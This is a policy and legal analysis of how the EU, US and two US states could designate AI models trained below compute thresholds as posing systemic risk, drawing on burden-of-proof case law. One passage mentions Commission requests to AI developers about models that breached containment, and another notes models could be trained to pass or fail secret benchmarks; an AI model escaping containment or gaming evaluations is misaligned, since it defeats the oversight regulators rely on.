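### What designation requires and how it can end

Designation brings the same Article 55 duties that apply to models above the threshold. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists adversarial testing as one of these duties. In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the model misbehave.

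Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of this part of the Act, lists the ways providers can prove that they comply. Until the EU publishes a harmonized technical standard, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice. Once a standard exists, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A small company may find this last option the most expensive, because it has to both design and defend its methods.

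A designation has no expiry date. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess whether the model still presents systemic risks under Annex XIII. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but need not reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

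Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, providers have an incentive to submit their favorable evidence before designation. Evidence that already existed at that point does not qualify, so a provider that holds back a favorable test result cannot use it to seek reassessment six months later. A complaint that the Commission misread the original evidence belongs in court. New facts might include a sharp fall in the number of users, or the removal of tools that had made the model more autonomous. Removing tools would carry less weight for an open-weight model, because users could add them back.

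### A comparison that moves

The equivalence test compares a model with the most advanced models, which keep improving. In 2025, models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trailed the most advanced models by about 7 to 14 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. If "equivalent" means equal to the best model available when the decision is made, small models will usually not meet the test, even if they can do everything that alarmed regulators a year earlier.

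Recital 111 uses a more generous comparison, describing individual decisions as covering models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold." Some models above the threshold are several years old. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a late-2024 model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP by using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026. The new model would be equivalent to one that the threshold captures, but about 28 points behind the best models available at the time.

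A provider would answer that EU courts use recitals to interpret an article, not to override it, and that Article 3 refers to the most advanced models. The Commission could reply that the article uses the plural and specifies no number or date. But the Commission's own questions and answers give the provider some support. They state that the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models, which implies that the category should change as models advance.

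The provider can also argue that a weaker model may add little to what an attacker can do if much stronger models are already on sale. This is reasonable when the stronger models are equally easy to misuse. It is much less convincing when their providers monitor users and refuse dangerous requests, while anyone can download and modify the small model. Comparing capabilities alone does not capture that difference well, because it ignores safeguards.

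Newer and better models could also help a provider after designation. Six months later, it could cite them as a fact that has arisen since the decision, even though its own model would be as dangerous as before. The Commission could refuse, since the question on reassessment is whether the model still presents systemic risks, not whether it is still among the best. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has no comparable option. It can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the presumption does not lapse as the model ages.

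The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. It may amend Annex XIII to specify and update the criteria, and Article 51(3) allows it to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. For example, it could adopt fixed performance levels on tests of cyberattack skills, so that a model reaching one would remain relevant however far the frontier moved. It could not use these powers to change the definition in Article 3, so a provider could still challenge a fixed level far below the current frontier.

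### Dangerous models that are not general-purpose

These powers apply only to general-purpose models. Springflod's *Annex XIII* reproduces the Act's definition, which requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so the powers generally do not cover a dangerous small model that a company keeps in its laboratory.

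The 10^23 FLOP figure in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is an indication that a model is general-purpose, but it is not conclusive in either direction. For instance, a speech-transcription model may exceed 10^23 FLOP and still be too narrow to qualify.

The genome model Evo 2 exceeded the guidelines' compute figure about 22-fold, but its output is DNA, so it may not count as general-purpose. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers considered models that handle them. But the Commission can use the annex only after establishing that a model is general-purpose. A pure genome model could therefore be more dangerous than any chatbot of its size and still fall outside the Commission's power to designate. The Commission might argue that designing many kinds of genomes counts as a wide range of tasks, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of the definition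 and go beyond its own guidelines.

A language model that a developer has trained further on virology or hacking more easily meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model, because it can usually still write, translate, summarize and program. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a provider cannot avoid it merely by selling a versatile model as a specialist tool.

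Very small language models may eventually cause a different problem. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, just below the guidelines' figure of 10^23. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^23 after about two years and seven months. The Commission could still treat such a model as general-purpose, because the statutory definition contains no compute figure, but it would first have to explain why its own figure was misleading.

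### What the Commission has done by December 2026

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced designating any model below 10^25 FLOP, receiving a qualified alert, or proposing to change Annex XIII. The best recent evidence is the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which reports that the panel's experts, who took up their posts in June, met on 23 November to scope their initial work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. They had also contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), on the meeting of 18 November, does not mention designations or thresholds either.

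An alert could go unannounced, because Article 90 does not require publication. A designation would be harder to keep confidential, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The Commission "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models in an internal document from February, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria that year, and lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Experts coordinated by the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already developed methods for deciding when a model is general-purpose and when it might pose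 systemic risk (JRC, 2025).

The threshold review could make designation more important. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the classification. Bertuzzi later wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, every model between the current threshold and the new one would lose the presumption, and the Commission would have to make an individual case for designating any it considered dangerous.

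The Commission would have few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. However, Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, and that it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels could alert the Commission to a small model even if the provider does not notify it.

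Whether a model falls below the threshold usually depends on the provider's own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. If a provider has undercounted, the Commission can show that the true total exceeds 10^25 and rely on the presumption instead of the equivalence test.

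### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

President Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14409 contains no compute threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It instead tells several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

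In principle, this test suits small models better than the EU's does, because it measures a dangerous ability directly and does not require a model to be general or to match the best models. A small model trained only to find software flaws could qualify. But the order does not cover biological or chemical capabilities, so a dangerous genome model would fall outside this test too.

The consequences are much lighter than in the EU. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They may also help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or preclearance requirement. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court and includes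 no procedure for reassessment.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Non-participation is a particular risk for small models. The largest American companies have continuing relationships with the government, but a startup or a foreign developer of open-weight models may have no reason to ask for a review.

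The government also has other ways to act, even though participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) even calls the new framework a "de facto" licensing system.

The government finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework was unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner listed the question of which models it covers as open.

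There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass or fail them, and realistic tests of hacking ability may contain attack methods or details of unpatched flaws. Publishing the threshold would also reveal to hostile governments what American agencies consider dangerous. These arguments support withholding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are much weaker for the framework's procedures, from which a developer could learn how to request a review, what evidence to submit and how the government will protect the developer's data. Withholding the procedures puts developers who did not review the draft at a disadvantage, with little security justification.

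Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and staff and do not depend on developers for money. Their review would take time and money, but it would let independent experts catch errors without exposing the tests. It would not give the developer a way to contest a designation.

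### Who can change the scope in California and New York

The state laws apply to every model above 10^26 operations, so a state can cover a smaller model only by changing the general rule. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation. The enacted version instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The legislature must pass a new law to change either definition.

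The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple a definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These considerations favor compute over capability tests, for the same reasons lawmakers originally chose compute. California could lower the threshold and still follow them, but it would probably find it harder to adopt a capability-based test like the one in Annex XIII.

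Legislative control gives developers more certainty than letting one official designate models, but it is slow. A recommendation followed by a bill and a delayed start date could easily take about 15 months, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold.

New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to carry out the act. These rules can set the form and timing of developers' filings, for example. An agency with general rulemaking power ordinarily cannot change a number that the legislature wrote into a statute, so a rule extending the act to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would need express authority. Such a rule would also apply to a whole class of models, so to cover one dangerous small model, New York would have to apply the same duties to every other model that met the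 definition.

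## Burden and standard of proof

How much a regulator must prove to designate a single model depends on whether the model is above or below the compute threshold. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be.

Suppose a provider trains one model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and another with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and both get the same mixed results on tests of hacking skill. In the EU, only the larger model is subject to stricter duties, because the provider must show that it poses no systemic risk, while the European Commission must show that the smaller one does, and the mixed results are not enough to meet either burden.

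The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can dispute the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, or argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite having them. The provider must supply the evidence in either case. Under Article 52(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission must reject the second argument if the provider does not substantiate and demonstrate it.

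Below the threshold, the Commission must show with its own evidence that the model is equivalent under Annex XIII. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts and regulators could use compute as an indicator of risk even where no formal threshold applies. For a small model, the provider would cite training compute as evidence of modest capability, and the Commission would reply that the same amount of compute yields more capability every year.

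EU courts presume that Commission decisions are lawful, so a provider that challenges a designation in court has to identify an error in it. It does not have to prove that the model is harmless, because the designation also fails if the Commission's evidence cannot support its conclusion.

### Four levels of proof

Regulators can investigate a model, presume that it is dangerous, designate it as high-risk or block it. The consequences of a mistake differ greatly between these steps, and so does the evidence each step requires.

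| Level of proof | Who must show what | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | The regulator or its advisers point to specific facts | Opening an inquiry |
| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator shows one fact, such as compute; the provider must disprove the conclusion | Applying stricter duties without a full investigation |
| Reasoned finding | The regulator proves its case in a written decision that a court can review | Designating a small model |
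| Proof to a court | The government persuades a judge before the measure takes effect | Blocking a model |

Reason to suspect is a low standard because an inquiry puts little burden on the provider. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. For an AI model, one alarming test result or a detailed report from a whistleblower should be enough to open an inquiry, though neither would justify designation by itself.

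A presumption saves the regulator work, but it is only as reliable as the link between the fact that triggers it and the conclusion drawn from that fact. The AI Act also uses a presumption for a model's reach, set at 10,000 registered business users. Companies can dispute such counts, as Zalando did under the Digital Services Act.

The most important standard for small models is a reasoned finding. Judges check whether the regulator applied the right legal test, considered the relevant evidence and reached a conclusion the evidence can support, rather than deciding afresh whether the model is dangerous.

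Blocking a model can destroy a provider's business, so there is a strong argument for making the government go to court first. American courts already have a demanding test for emergency orders. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which they said could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged and held that a party seeking such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Commission can itself require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the provider can go to court afterwards.

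### How EU courts review complex evidence

EU judges developed their approach to uncertain predictions largely in merger cases. In 2001 the Commission prohibited Tetra Laval, the group that makes Tetra Pak cartons, from buying Sidel, a French maker of plastic-bottle machines. The Commission predicted that Tetra Laval would use its dominance in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The EU courts found the evidence for that prediction too weak and annulled the prohibition.

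In its 2005 judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must still review how it interprets the evidence. They must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the Commission's conclusion.

This test almost certainly carries over to the AI Act. The Court has applied the same formula outside merger law, for example to state aid in Spain v Lenzing (2007), and the argument for designating an AI model involves a similarly long chain of predictions, that someone will obtain the model, misuse it successfully and cause large-scale harm. A score from the wrong version of a model would fail for accuracy, and a score that testers could not reproduce would fail for reliability. A file that left out the tests on which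 the model did badly would fail for completeness, even if every result in it was correct.

The standard of proof became clearer in 2023 with the CK Telecoms judgment of the CJEU, the EU's highest court. The Commission had blocked the owner of the British mobile network Three from buying its rival O2. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision in 2020, partly because the Commission had not shown a "strong probability" of serious harm to competition. The CJEU ruled that the General Court had applied the wrong standard and sent the case back. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the Commission needs "a sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence" that its conclusion is "more likely than not" to be right.

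According to Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment* (2023), neither the complexity of a case nor the need to predict the future raises the standard of proof. The judgment did not lower the demands on the evidence either. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) concluded that the Tetra Laval approach to court review had survived.

It is less certain that the "more likely than not" standard applies to designation. The Court derived it from the Merger Regulation, under which the Commission must either clear or prohibit a notified merger. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, so it can also do nothing. A provider could argue that an exceptional power needs stronger proof, while the Commission could argue that a safety law needs less. Still, the Commission would be wise to meet the merger standard on the central factual question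 of whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. A decision that found equivalence only possible would be hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 51.

### Precaution and unproven harm

The Commission needs less certainty that harm will occur. Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions may act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. The leading case, Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council of the EU banned it in feed because bacteria that developed resistance in animals might pass it to people. Pfizer argued, among other things, that the institutions had mishandled the risk assessment and misapplied the principle. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

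*Precautionary Principle* quotes the two limits the court set. Institutions do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real and serious, but they must assess the risk before they act and cannot rely on a "purely hypothetical approach" based on scientifically unverified conjecture.

The AI Act does not state the precautionary principle as a test for designation, but EU courts treat it as a general principle of law. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) explains that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health and consumer safety. It should therefore also apply to risks such as biological weapons or attacks on hospitals, though it fits purely economic harm less well. The Act's definition of systemic risk has a similar effect, because it covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as well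 as actual ones.

These standards apply to different facts. If the Commission finds that a small model is as good at breaking into computer networks as a model above the threshold, it should be able to show that this finding is probably correct. For the risk that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital, the Commission needs a scientifically supported account of how that could happen, but does not have to show that it probably will.

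Pfizer also affects how the Commission should use expert advice. A scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council banned it anyway. The court upheld the ban, but held that an institution that departs from a scientific opinion must give specific reasons of comparable scientific quality. If the AI Act's scientific panel advised against designating a model, the Commission could still designate it, but would have to answer the panel's technical reasoning and not just state a political concern.

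### Designations below a threshold in digital markets

The EU has already designated services that fell below a numerical threshold, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This law imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach consumers. As the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) explains, a company is presumptively a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

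- It has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three EU countries.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has met those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company above the DMA's thresholds may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also investigate a service below them and designate it on other grounds, such as customers' difficulty in switching. The AI Act has much the same structure. But the DMA deals with market power, which shows up in sales and user numbers, whereas a model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone tests for it.

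The Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for its tablet operating system, iPadOS, in April 2024, although iPadOS had too few end users to meet the thresholds. Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission must try to finish such an investigation within 12 months, and this one took less than eight. RTÉ reported that iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users. The Commission found that the number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to increase. According to *EU Commission designates iPadOS as gatekeeper*, the Commission also found that Apple used its wider range of products to discourage customers from leaving.

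The closest AI parallel to iPadOS would be a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP that has very strong results on dangerous tasks. The precedent helps less with a model trained at a tenth of the threshold, because the Commission could not call that a near miss and would have to rely almost entirely on the model's results.

The investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud computing services in the EU, went further. The Commission opened them on 18 November 2025 and in June 2026 reached the preliminary view that both services were important gateways despite not meeting the thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It pointed to the companies' turnover and investment, the high cost of switching and the growing role of their AI tools. Both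 companies could then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing.

The Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 8 December 2026 and gave the companies six months to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that it had consulted customers, competitors and software vendors. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Amazon's case could lead EU judges to say more about what evidence a designation below a threshold requires.

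These investigations took almost 13 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold each year, and at that rate it would fall to less than a sixth during an investigation of that length. Cloud providers that have led the market for nearly two decades will still be there when an inquiry ends, but by then a model's weights may have spread across the internet.

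### ByteDance's failed rebuttal

ByteDance's case shows how hard it is for a company to rebut a presumption. Its social network TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but argued that they gave a misleading picture because most of its market value came from China, its EU turnover was low, and many TikTok users also used rival networks. It described itself as a challenger that Meta and Alphabet were successfully copying.

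The General Court dismissed ByteDance's action in July 2024. The DMA allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally", and only if the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. ByteDance therefore had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption did not hold, and raising doubts was not enough. According to the CJEU's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the court reasoned that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and that young users in particular spent more time on it than on other networks. This rapid growth made it hard for ByteDance to argue that it was merely a challenger to established rivals.

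The Commission also made mistakes, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*. It wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, and it never told ByteDance that it considered the company to have an ecosystem, meaning a set of linked services. The court upheld the designation because other grounds were sufficient. A regulator should therefore give several independent reasons for a designation, so that one mistake does not invalidate the whole decision.

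ByteDance appealed, and in October 2026 Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal, in an opinion that does not bind the Court. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling" and would make the Commission open an investigation if they are. Schrepel contrasts this with ordinary competition law, where the authority bears the burden of proof and a company may bring new evidence to court.

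The presumption can still be rebutted. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. The Commission also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services after investigating them, although the decision on Microsoft's services is being challenged in court.

Article 52(2) of the AI Act closely follows the DMA's wording, including "exceptionally" and "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but leaves out "manifestly". The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could therefore argue that it faces a lower standard than ByteDance did. The Commission could answer that the standard is higher in one respect. Under the DMA, a company first needs only to cast enough doubt on the presumption to obtain an investigation. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage, and the provider must demonstrate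 the absence of systemic risk.

Neither standard applies to a small model. If TikTok had been below the thresholds, the Commission would have had to prove that it was an important gateway, and the fact that its users also used other networks might have counted for more. Evidence that is plausible but not compelling helps providers of small models in the same way.

### What American courts require

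No American law yet gives an agency the power to make binding designations of individual AI models. If Congress creates that power, a developer could challenge a designation under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion".

Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) gives the standard explanation of "arbitrary and capricious." The federal road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it concluded that drivers would detach the belts and so the belts might not save many lives. It had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal, holding that an agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts led to its choice.

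Some statutes require agency decisions to be supported by "substantial evidence", as does the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 for formal hearings. This means enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. A court may uphold an agency's decision under this standard even if it would have weighed the evidence differently. The standard governs the court's review and does not set how certain the agency must be when it decides.

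In the Benzene case, Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), the Supreme Court considered how certain an agency must be before it regulates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies linked benzene to leukemia, but mainly at much higher exposures, and OSHA had not established that 10 parts per million was dangerous. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

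The Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, which spoke for four of the nine justices, required OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk of harm. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, it said, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might be. OSHA did not need certainty and could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. OSHA later estimated the risk and, in 1987, adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

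A regulator would repeat OSHA's mistake if it argued that no level of hacking ability is safe and designated every model that can write an attack program. It could avoid this by estimating how much the model adds to what an attacker could otherwise do. The Benzene standard is stricter than Pfizer's because it requires American agencies to show that a significant risk probably exists, though not that the harm will probably happen.

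### MetLife and the cost of designation

The closest American precedent for designating a single company is MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016). The council, a group of federal financial regulators, can place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its financial distress could threaten the stability of the US financial system. It designated MetLife, then the largest American life insurer, in December 2014, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in March 2016.

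The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it assumed the company was already in distress and examined only the consequences. It also assumed that MetLife's failure would cause losses that spread to other institutions, without estimating their size or showing that they could destabilize the market. Judge Collyer found that the council had neither explained its change of approach nor adequately supported its prediction of damage.

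The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Judge Collyer relied on Michigan v. EPA, a Supreme Court ruling from the previous year that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before deciding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants' emissions of mercury and other pollutants. The cost could also affect the risk itself, since expensive duties might weaken the company the council wanted to protect.

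Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, because the government dropped its appeal in 2018 and no higher court reviewed it. American law also does not always require cost analysis. In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards, because Congress had told it to protect public health. An AI law that allowed designation where "appropriate" would probably require regulators to consider cost, while one that referred only to public safety might not.

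Annex XIII does not list the cost of compliance among the criteria for designation, but EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Pfizer judgment described cost-benefit analysis as an expression of the principle of proportionality. In BASF Agro v Commission (2018), the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed the costs and benefits of acting. A provider could cite this case if the Commission designated its model without considering what the duties would cost a small company.

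Regulators can weigh costs and benefits without knowing the exact probability of disaster. Suppose the stricter duties would cost the provider $2 million a year, and the feared event is a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage. Designation breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that attack by 0.2 percentage points. The regulator can then explain why testing and tighter security would probably achieve at least that reduction, and the provider can challenge each assumption. This calculation understates the benefit because it leaves out deaths and injuries.

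### Temporary action on limited evidence

American drug law has a faster procedure for dangers that change quickly. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the new substance legally until the government bans that too. To add a drug to its list of controlled substances, the government must normally consider eight factors and obtain a scientific and medical evaluation. Since 1984, the attorney general has been able to ban a new drug temporarily if this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety".

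In the shorter procedure for temporarily scheduling a drug under the Controlled Substances Act, the government mainly considers the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. The government must give 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended for a third while the normal procedure is under way. In Touby v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court upheld this procedure, rejecting the argument that Congress had delegated too much of its power.

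A similar power of temporary designation could suit small AI models, because developers can distill or fine-tune a new version in weeks. A regulator with good reason to suspect a dangerous capability could impose a few duties for six months, such as independent testing and protection of the model's weights, while it prepared a full decision. If it failed to prove its case in time, the duties would end. The AI Act has no such power.

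Drug regulation also shows the weaknesses of this approach. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban, then made it permanent in July 2025. An AI law would need a firm limit on renewals to prevent this. The drug law also bars direct court review of a temporary order, although a defendant can challenge the order in a criminal trial. An AI law should let providers get a hearing without risking punishment.

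Timing matters even more for open-weight models, because designation cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a temporary ban on a drug can still stop future sales. The power to designate would be most useful before release, when the Commission's existing powers generally do not yet apply.

### What a designation file must contain

These cases give a fairly clear picture of the file that a regulator needs before it designates a small model.

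| Part of the file | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, test methods, full results and repeat runs | Tetra Laval requires accurate and reliable evidence |
| Findings on every legal criterion, including those that favor the provider | Tetra Laval requires complete evidence |
| A comparison with named models above the threshold | Article 51 requires equivalence |
| A path from the capability to serious harm, with a range for its size | Pfizer rules out conjecture; Benzene and MetLife require more than assumptions |
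| The provider's objections and a reply to each | The provider has a right to be heard |
| Costs of the duties and any milder options | BASF Agro and Michigan v. EPA |
| Reasons for departing from the regulator's guidance or its experts' advice | MetLife and Pfizer |

The Commission should choose the comparison models before it sees the results and test all the models under the same conditions. If it compares the small model only with the weakest model above 10^25 FLOP, the provider will accuse it of picking the comparison to get the result it wanted.

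The provider needs enough time and information to respond usefully. The AI Act takes its procedural rights from EU product-safety rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. ByteDance had only a week to answer the Commission's preliminary views. A provider that has to rerun complex tests may need much longer. The Commission could keep dangerous test questions confidential and still disclose the model version, the scoring method and the score, so that the provider could find errors.

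### Whether precaution would justify designating anything

Critics of precaution can argue that almost any language model might help someone cause serious harm, for example by explaining chemistry to a poisoner or writing fluent emails for a fraudster. If the Commission has to show only a risk that is more than hypothetical, it could designate whichever models it liked.

This objection assumes that the Commission has to prove only a risk of harm. Under the AI Act, it must also establish that the model is general-purpose and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The precautionary principle does not help to prove either point. A chatbot that scores far below every model above the threshold does not become equivalent because the harm it might cause is serious. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats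 the principle as an internal limit on EU institutions' discretion, and the case law gives some support to that view. The General Court annulled the restrictions on fipronil on the same day that it upheld the Commission's restrictions on three other insecticides.

The objection has more force where the legal criteria are vague. Annex XIII does not weight its seven criteria, and the Commission may be able to designate a model for its impact alone. Judges also give regulators considerable discretion on technical questions. A provider cannot rely much on how the Commission treated its competitors, because the General Court held in ByteDance's case that the Commission must assess each company individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions about others. A popular model of ordinary ability is therefore more exposed to arbitrary designation than an obscure one. Before designating any model,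 the Commission could reduce this risk by publishing which results it would treat as evidence of equivalence and how much weight it would give to user numbers.

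## Benchmarks and capability tests as evidence

A regulator that wants to designate a small model will usually rest most of its case on tests. Test results can show that the model performs like models already under the stricter duties, which is the comparison the EU's AI Act requires. They can also show that the model gives people real help in causing serious harm, which supplies the link between capability and actual damage that a court will look for in the regulator's file. One test rarely shows both, since a model can answer graduate-level science questions as well as the best models on the market and still be mediocre at hacking.

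Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Researchers are still some way from developing such benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A provider will therefore nearly always find something to dispute in a test.

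### Exams, attack tests and trials with people

General benchmarks work like exams. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real problems in open-source software. Anyone can run these tests cheaply and in the same way on every model, so they are useful for comparing a model below a compute threshold with those above it.

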